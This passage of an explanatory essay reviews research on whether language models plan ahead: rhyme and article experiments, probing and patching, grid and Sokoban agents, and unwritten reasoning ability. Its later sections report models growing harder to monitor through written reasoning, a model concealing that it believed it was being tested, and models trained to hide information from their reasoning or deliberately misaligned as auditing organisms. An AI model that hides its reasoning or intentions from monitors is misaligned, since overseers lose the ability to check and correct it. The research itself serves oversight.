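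A newer method describes activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. In an example from Anthropic, which relies on decoding alone, the descriptions show the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit".

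### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen based their two requirements for planning on the findings about Claude. The first, forward planning, is that a representation causes the model to produce a later word. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for that word. The "an" in "an accountant" is about the simplest possible case, because the plan has to affect only the word immediately before "accountant".

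Researchers tested five sizes of the open model Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. In 105 of them, the intended noun required "an". A second task used subtraction. If there were five dogs and four went away, the model should continue "Now there" with "is", because one dog remains.

| Size of Qwen-3 (weights) | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed | Features for the planned noun |
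|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | rarely or never | seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | sometimes | slightly under half the time at 4 billion, always at 8 billion | far fewer active when the model wrongly avoids "an" |
| 14 billion | more than 80% of the time | always | many active, whether or not it chooses correctly |

The small models could do the subtraction when they reached the number, but the answer did not influence the verb before it. They produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

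To test whether the models use these features, Hanna and Ameisen set the features to zero in cases where a model had chosen the correct article. When that article was "an", this made the model less likely to write it. Multiplying the features by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the two mid-sized models. Amplifying random features did not help. These interventions had little effect when the correct article was "a", probably because "a" is so common that a model can write it without knowing the noun.

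A feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" only because the two words often occur together. To check this, the researchers changed the feature while holding all the others fixed, and its effect on "an" was much weaker. So the feature works largely through other features that control the choice of article, which is closer to using a plan than to a direct association between the words.

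The ability did not carry over to every similar task. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no model wrote "la" more than 60% of the time when it was needed. Few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of case, starting with those that matter most for the training loss.

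Ordinary training also puts limited pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, much as it supplies the first node of the correct arm in a star graph. Hanna and Ameisen expect reinforcement learning on a model's own text to create more pressure, since the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Does the line prepare for its rhyme?

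A rhyming couplet allows a longer plan than the choice between "a" and "an" does. Qwen-3 14B found an exact rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines, but mostly without building the second line around it. Hanna and Ameisen report that the model starts the second line with little planning, and that features marking the approaching line break later cause it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When they amplified these features early in the line, the larger models rhymed more than two words too soon. Sometimes the models then kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

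The researchers then changed the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the condition for forward planning. The middle of the second line also changed, but backward planning requires the new words to suit the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and changed versions of the second line, then let the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changed words did not make that rhyme more likely.

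Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion weights. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations at the end of many lines with each rhyme and took the difference:

v = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

They added v at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. In one example, the first line ended with "a bird's wing", and Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

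They tested for backward planning by removing the first line and the last word, then asking the model to complete what was left. A fragment such as "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even to a reader who doesn't know that a rhyme is needed. Every model completed the fragments with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The models completed fragments from steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary fragments with the original one.

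The different tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen's test leaves the first line in place, so the model can look up the rhyme at the last moment whatever the second line contains. This could hide a modest contribution from the second line. Maar and colleagues' test removes that help, so it is more sensitive, but it may also detect something weaker than a plan. "Light", "night" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound. A vector averaged over lines that end in such words might push the next line towards their shared subject, which would make one of those words a likely ending even without a plan.

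The test by Maar and colleagues also doesn't show how early the preparation begins, because it removes only the last word. A model that selects "in the night" only three words before the end would pass. Hanna and Ameisen found features that seem to plan such short phrases in a minority of couplets, mainly in their larger models. When they activated these features in children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". Both sets of results could therefore come from planning only a few words ahead. The evidence that a planned word shapes a whole line is strongest for Claude.

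Maar and colleagues also steered models towards different answers to questions, for example from "an eye" to "a heart". This changed how often the models used "a" and "an" in all 23 models, including those with only a billion weights. The result doesn't contradict the failures of the small Qwen models, because a shift in how often a model chooses an article is a much weaker requirement than choosing it reliably. On most measures, models further trained to follow instructions showed stronger planning than their base versions, which is consistent with the idea that later training adds pressure to plan.

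### Where does the model keep the rhyme?

In Claude, the planned word appeared at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same pattern in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme word from activations at the line break and at the tokens after it. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break. In Gemma-3, the line break's advantage over the next token grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion. But on ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

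To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched in activations from a first line with a different last word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often this produced a rhyme with the other word when they replaced the activations in all layers at one position.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
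| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Up to about layer 30 of 62, changing the last word redirected the rhyme. After that, the last word lost most of its influence and the line break became the main influence. Replacing a single layer at the line break redirected up to 63% of completions. The exact figure is uncertain because it is an average over only five pairs of lines, with results from 40% to 90%.

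Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui changed only the information passing through these heads and redirected 57% of completions, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. Patching the three heads that attend most strongly to the last word had almost no effect, and patching random sets of heads had none.

The other models encode the rhyme at the line break but seem to hardly use it there. A probe may succeed at that position just because the model has copied information from the last word before the break. The high figures for that last word are also weak evidence of planning. Replacing its activations in every layer is much like changing the word in the prompt, so a model that improvised and looked back only when it needed a rhyme would respond in the same way. Maar and colleagues count successful steering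 at the last word as evidence of forward planning, which seems too generous unless the words between it and the rhyme also prepare for the rhyme.

The two groups mostly agree about the line break. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than either. Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes Gemma-3-27B. Their patching measured only the final rhyme, so by itself it is evidence for forward planning but not for backward planning.

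Maar and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence for Gemma2 9B. They looked at places in the second line where steering changed the next phrase, such as from "every trick" to "sun and rain" after "enduring". Two attention heads attended to the end of the first line at these places. Changing only those heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the choice of phrase in four couplets. The heads had little role in answering questions, which again suggests that models learn separate mechanisms for different tasks.

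### How far ahead does a plan reach?

The distance seems to depend on what the task demands. *Internal Planning in Language Models* describes small transformers trained on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs. The researchers compressed each model's processing of the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, a, and the state in which it chose a later token into another, b. They then measured the mutual information between the two:

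I = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

This measure is zero if the codes are independent, and grows as one reveals more about the other. In the grammar, where nearby words matter most, the information about the tenth token after the first was only about a fifth of the information about the first. When the model had to find two nodes between a start and a goal, its processing of the prompt was more informative about the second node than about the first. This would be expected if the model worked backwards from the goal, but it is only a correlation.

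Hanna and Ameisen found that probes could predict a model's later choice, but a causal test of whether the model had planned it mostly failed. Earlier researchers had trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story, and had described the result as planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with several models, and the probes did about as well on Llama-3 8B as in the earlier work. They then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a story that had led to a different animal. The model introduced that other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually kept its original choice. The wording of the sentences wasn't specific to the chosen animal either, since "small, curious" could describe many animals besides a fox. The probes may have picked up hints about which animal was likely before the model had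 settled on one.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose a reason why plans might appear short-lived. They treat a model as weighing possible complete responses s to a prompt I according to Bayes' rule:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s)

P(s) is how likely the response is in general, and P(I | s) is how well it fits the prompt. Yan and colleagues argue that text written by people differs from what the model would write, so the model is less certain which response fits the prompt. At first it relies on P(s), and its initial plan may be wrong. As it writes more of its own text, it becomes more certain and switches to a better plan. Activations from the start of a response would then predict later words poorly, even if the model had planned the whole response.

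They tested this by asking two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to guess the heights of 60 people in a row. As the list grew, the models' activations became much better at predicting the third number ahead. Towards the end, the activations explained nearly 80% of the variation in that number for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. But the models always chose the most likely next token. Text generated this way often becomes repetitive, and a repetitive list is easy to predict without any planning.

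In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn around a fixed average and had to continue the series. Their first numbers were often too low, and later ones moved towards the right average. With a true average of 10, for example, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When Yan and colleagues gave it 64 of its own numbers instead, the first new one averaged 9.4, as their account predicts. The results across all seven true averages were less clear. Llama's first number came significantly closer to the true average in three cases and moved significantly further away in two, while Qwen's never changed significantly. The models therefore do start wrong and then correct themselves in some conditions, but a model that adjusts one number at a time could produce the same pattern. Yan and colleagues caution that ordinary text may not follow it.

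### Routes before and after written reasoning

The grid-world experiments with GPT-OSS-20B are closer to planning in the usual sense, because the model has to choose a series of moves. Arghal and colleagues trained a small decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations, once just before it began its written reasoning and once just after. The decoder predicted all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its early predictions to guess the later ones. A predicted move counted as correct only if it and all the moves before it were right.

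From activations before the reasoning, the decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. From activations after the reasoning, it reached 66.5%. It got five moves in a row right 7.3% of the time from the earlier activations, slightly more often than from the later ones, while random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. Only the results from before the reasoning are evidence about unwritten plans, because by the end the model may already have written the route down.

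Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. Routes often continue in the same direction, so a decoder that recovered only the rough direction of the goal would do better than chance over several moves. The activations contain that kind of information. A nonlinear probe reconstructed about 75% of the grid squares before the reasoning and 60% after it, while a linear probe reconstructed only about 39% before it. The decoded maps tended to blur the positions of the agent and the goal over neighbouring squares.

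Some of the agent's mistakes may come from this blurred map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This doesn't prove that the agent was following the decoded map, because in an open grid two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal, so some matches will occur by chance.

Arghal and colleagues mostly failed to change the agent's moves by altering its activations. They patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer at the positions where they had trained the probes had no effect. The moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. The first is much like giving the model a different grid, and the second replaces nearly everything that determines its answer, so neither shows that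 the model stores a route and follows it.

### Do the models compare alternatives?

None of these experiments shows a language model comparing several possible plans against a goal. The closest case is Claude's "rabbit" and "habit", which were both active before the line began. When the researchers suppressed one, the other took its place. But "rabbit" may have been stronger only because the first line mentions a carrot. The researchers did not find a step at which the model evaluated the line each word would lead to.

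*Internal Planning in Language Models* reports information about unused correct paths, but this doesn't show that the network compares paths either. A network that traces every connection back from the goal would mark both correct paths without ranking them. On the longer problems, a version trained to predict several tokens at once solved 85%, while the ordinary version solved 60%. It also held more information about the unused path relative to the decoy. On the shorter problems it held less, so the training method had no consistent effect on this information.

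Rhyming is also a poor test of whether a model compares candidate words, because many words will do and the model can use the first one it finds. The best of these experiments have found an intended word that influences the words before it. This is look-ahead, and in Claude it can shape a whole line, but it falls short of search. The star-graph experiments give another reason not to assume more than look-ahead, because large models trained to find a path in a single pass discovered strategies only a few steps deep.

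## How far do findings from small networks carry to frontier models?

Findings from small networks cover when training leads to search, which algorithms result, and which methods detect them. Each kind of finding could carry over to frontier models without the others. For example, a probe might work well on a large model even if that model searches differently or not at all.

### What training rewards

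The small networks had favourable conditions for learning to search. Each trained on a single task, often with millions of examples, and received a clear signal of success. Because the Sokoban agent could output only moves, it also had to work out its route in its activations, though it could gain time by walking in circles.

Developers, by contrast, pretrain frontier models to predict the next token in a huge variety of text. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the models for solving tasks such as programming problems, usually letting them write out their reasoning first.

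Writing out intermediate steps reduces the pressure on a model to search internally, partly because it removes the limit on sequential steps. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so a network that can follow only eight edges of a graph in a single pass can follow a much longer chain by writing down each node. Written procedures are also easier to learn. A search within one pass may get no reward until every step works, but a pretrained model can already write rough attempts that sometimes succeed, and reward reinforces whatever it wrote when they do. Once the written method solves the task, an internal search would add little reward.

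Xu and colleagues chose next-token prediction over reinforcement learning for their star-graph experiments because reinforcement learning usually lets a model write intermediate steps, which makes it hard to force the model to plan internally.

Training still puts some pressure on models to do more in each forward pass. Penalizing long answers has this effect, and pretraining may too, because people leave out most of the thinking behind what they write. For example, the record of a chess game usually gives the moves without the analysis, so a model can predict the next move well only if it works out the move or recognizes the position in a single pass.

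### Search in words and pictures

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a model that plans in its visible output in Sokoban and three other environments. It has 14 billion weights and produces text and images. Before acting, it proposes a move, draws the board it expects to result, and continues from the drawing. The researchers first trained it on examples in several formats. One version followed a single plan, another also checked alternative moves along the way, and another compared complete plans before choosing.

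The researchers tested whether the model uses its drawings by replacing them. The single-plan version, trained on levels with two boxes, played levels with four and saw the real board once every five moves. It solved 40% with its own drawings and 43% with correct pictures of the future boards. It solved 1% with blank images and none with out-of-date pictures of the real board. The out-of-date pictures look normal, so unfamiliar input can't explain that failure. The predicted consequences of its moves evidently influence what the model does, which was the hardest part of planning to establish in the original Sokoban agents.

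Levels that test delayed consequences show how much it helps to consider alternatives. Here the models had to plan without seeing the real board again:

| Model | 2 boxes | 3 boxes | 4 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without drawings | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| Single plan | 22% | 39% | 27% |
| Checks alternative moves | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| Compares complete plans | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, not trained on the task | 44% | 23% | 17% |
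| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not trained on the task | 74% | 42% | 19% |

Comparing complete plans helped greatly with two boxes but not with four, perhaps because errors in the drawings build up over longer plans. The two commercial models' scores may partly reflect how well they read pictures of a board.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only solving the task. The version that compared complete plans began to generate just one, and tried another only when it predicted that the first would fail. The version that checked alternative moves did so more often, increasingly at pushes that could make a level unsolvable. The examples had not contained these habits, but they had already taught the model to search. The experiment therefore shows that reward can improve a written search, but not that reward would produce one without such examples.

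This kind of search fits the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer more closely than what the original Sokoban network does, because the model forms whole plans, predicts their outcomes and compares them. It is also much easier to oversee. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that people can check written reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and warns that developers' choices about how to build and train models could take away this opportunity.

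### How much can models do without writing?

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models reason without writing out their steps by comparing them with people on 43 benchmarks. A model has a time horizon of ten minutes if it must answer immediately and still solves half of the problems that typically take a person ten minutes.

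A later post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts this OpenAI model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. That would mean this ability has been growing considerably faster than before. The range is wide because Astra's scores on some existing benchmarks are too close to perfect to be informative, and the post calls for new, longer tasks.

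A model can have a 20-minute horizon without searching internally for the equivalent of 20 minutes. A person may spend most of that time recalling a theorem or doing arithmetic, which a model may do quickly by recognition or in parallel. Star graphs don't allow these shortcuts, so they measure depth of search, which the time horizon doesn't. GPT-5.4, an earlier model, managed only seven steps on them, which is compatible with the 20-minute horizon.

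Others report the same trend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

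### The link to pretraining

Researchers at OpenAI have connected this trend to how well a model predicts text. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought if their pretrained versions have lower perplexity. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

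Some changes of architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead increase a model's control over its own chain of thought. If a model can control what that text contains, the absence of a plan from it is weaker evidence that the model has no plan. Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

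In the post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, which collects further evidence, draganover (2026) also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to answer without written reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish both figures. But the correlation doesn't show what the models have learned, because better knowledge, better heuristics and longer internal procedures would all lower perplexity and raise scores on immediate answers.

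If unwritten ability depends on pretraining, it should have grown unevenly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Most progress in the earlier period came from reinforcement learning and written reasoning. This pattern fits the reports of a sharp rise in unwritten ability during 2026. But the figures come from a small amount of test text, and the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement.

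The architecture of frontier models may also be changing. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If the report is right, developers have adopted the feature that most clearly helped small networks learn a repeated step. But earlier looped language models seemed mainly to repeat general processing, so a loop in a frontier model would make internal search more plausible but would not be evidence of it.

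### Would the same algorithms appear?

Researchers could read the Sokoban network's plan because its activations have the same layout as the board. A language model has a set of activations for each token, so their layout follows the text rather than the problem it describes.

If a user asks a model to move a company's records to a new database, no token position corresponds to "the step after the backup". The model's plan could be at the end of the request, spread over many tokens, or split among layers. Even when models plan rhymes, where researchers know what to look for, the position that mattered differed from model to model.

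The contents of a plan are also harder to recognize. A square on a Sokoban board has only five possible labels for the next push, but there is no such list of everything a language model might be about to do. Hanna and Ameisen found that the features for a planned word seem to represent just the word, whether or not the model is planning. If a feature for "accountant" is active, the model may be about to write the word, or may only have read something about accountants. In their Spanish task, the features for the coming noun responded to the English word, which lacks the grammatical gender needed to choose between "el" and "la". This may partly explain why the models often chose the wrong article.

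The Sokoban network's weights are easier to interpret because once researchers understand how a kernel extends a route at one square, they understand how it does so across the whole board. In an ordinary transformer, the same search step may look completely different from one layer to the next.

Some general strategies might still recur in frontier models. The most likely is working backwards from the goal, which researchers have found in a small transformer that climbs trees, in one half of the Sokoban network's route-building, and probably in language models fine-tuned on star graphs. There is less reason to expect it in a task such as writing a persuasive report, which has no single last step to work back from.

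Networks can use different algorithms even for the same game. The original Sokoban network extends separate routes and never predicts a whole future board, while the model in *Train an Imaginative Agent* predicts one board after another, forwards from the present. The researchers chose that format, but the difference shows how much a network's procedure can depend on where it does its computation.

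### From full accounts to translations

Reading the algorithm from the weights gave the best evidence about the Sokoban network, but interpretability teams at two leading companies have moved away from trying to do this for whole language models. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems whose solution would directly improve safety. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and explain how they interact, but a complete account proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

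Translating activations into text has worked better. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

In the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the describing and rebuilding models start as copies of the model under study. Training rewards them only for accurate rebuilding, not explicitly for descriptions that are true or easy to read, so a description could be plausible but partly invented. When the researchers examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Given the risk that the descriptions were wrong, they checked this finding with other methods.

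Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts from a model's middle layers. It uses Jacobians, tables of how strongly small changes in one set of numbers affect another, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of activations that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate values that a model uses in its reasoning. They describe the work as preliminary. In research on search, such a tool could show which places on a route a model considers before it answers, but researchers would still need interventions to show that the model compares them.

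Not everyone thinks full accounts are out of reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, though the essay calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, understanding individual neurons would not show which ones together make up a plan.

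### Known answers and misleading specimens

Model organisms are useful for checking methods because researchers know what the methods should find. For example, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) tested its evaluations on simple models trained to hide information from their written reasoning. Researchers could similarly use a small planner to test tools that detect search. If a tool missed the competing routes in the Sokoban network, or reported search in a network that only follows a fixed rule, they would have less reason to trust it on a model they don't understand.

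The newest tools don't always work on the smallest model organisms. The Sokoban network produces no text, so researchers can't make copies of it that describe its activations in words. Testing this method would require a language model with a known internal search, and even the clearest search found in a small transformer is over artificial graphs rather than ordinary language.

Model organisms can also mislead researchers. Cammarata gives the example of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that became a standard subject of interpretability research. Many of its neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers widely concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, and built tools to separate those concepts. Cammarata attributes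 much of this overlap to flaws in InceptionV1's design and to weak tools. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to at least 99% without changing the network's size or training data. If this is right, a peculiarity of one network influenced the field's methods for years.

Deliberately trained organisms raise a similar concern, because they may be easier to detect than models that develop the same behaviour naturally. In an automated test on an intentionally misaligned model, AI investigators did better with the translations from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues than without them. With the translations, they could succeed even without the model's training data, which human auditors had needed in an earlier, similar exercise. The researchers could score this test because they knew the right answer. They didn't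 have one for Claude Opus 4.6, so agreement between methods supports their findings but can't show how much they missed.

A fair comparison would match model organisms with models that developed the same behaviour naturally and from known causes. The nearest evidence, from AuditBench, compares organisms only with one another. Auditing success there depended so heavily on how researchers had implanted a behaviour that such results are a poor guide to behaviours nobody implanted. They could overstate or understate how easy those behaviours are to find. Overstatement seems more likely, because training for one specific behaviour may leave a more concentrated trace than a behaviour that develops gradually alongside everything else.
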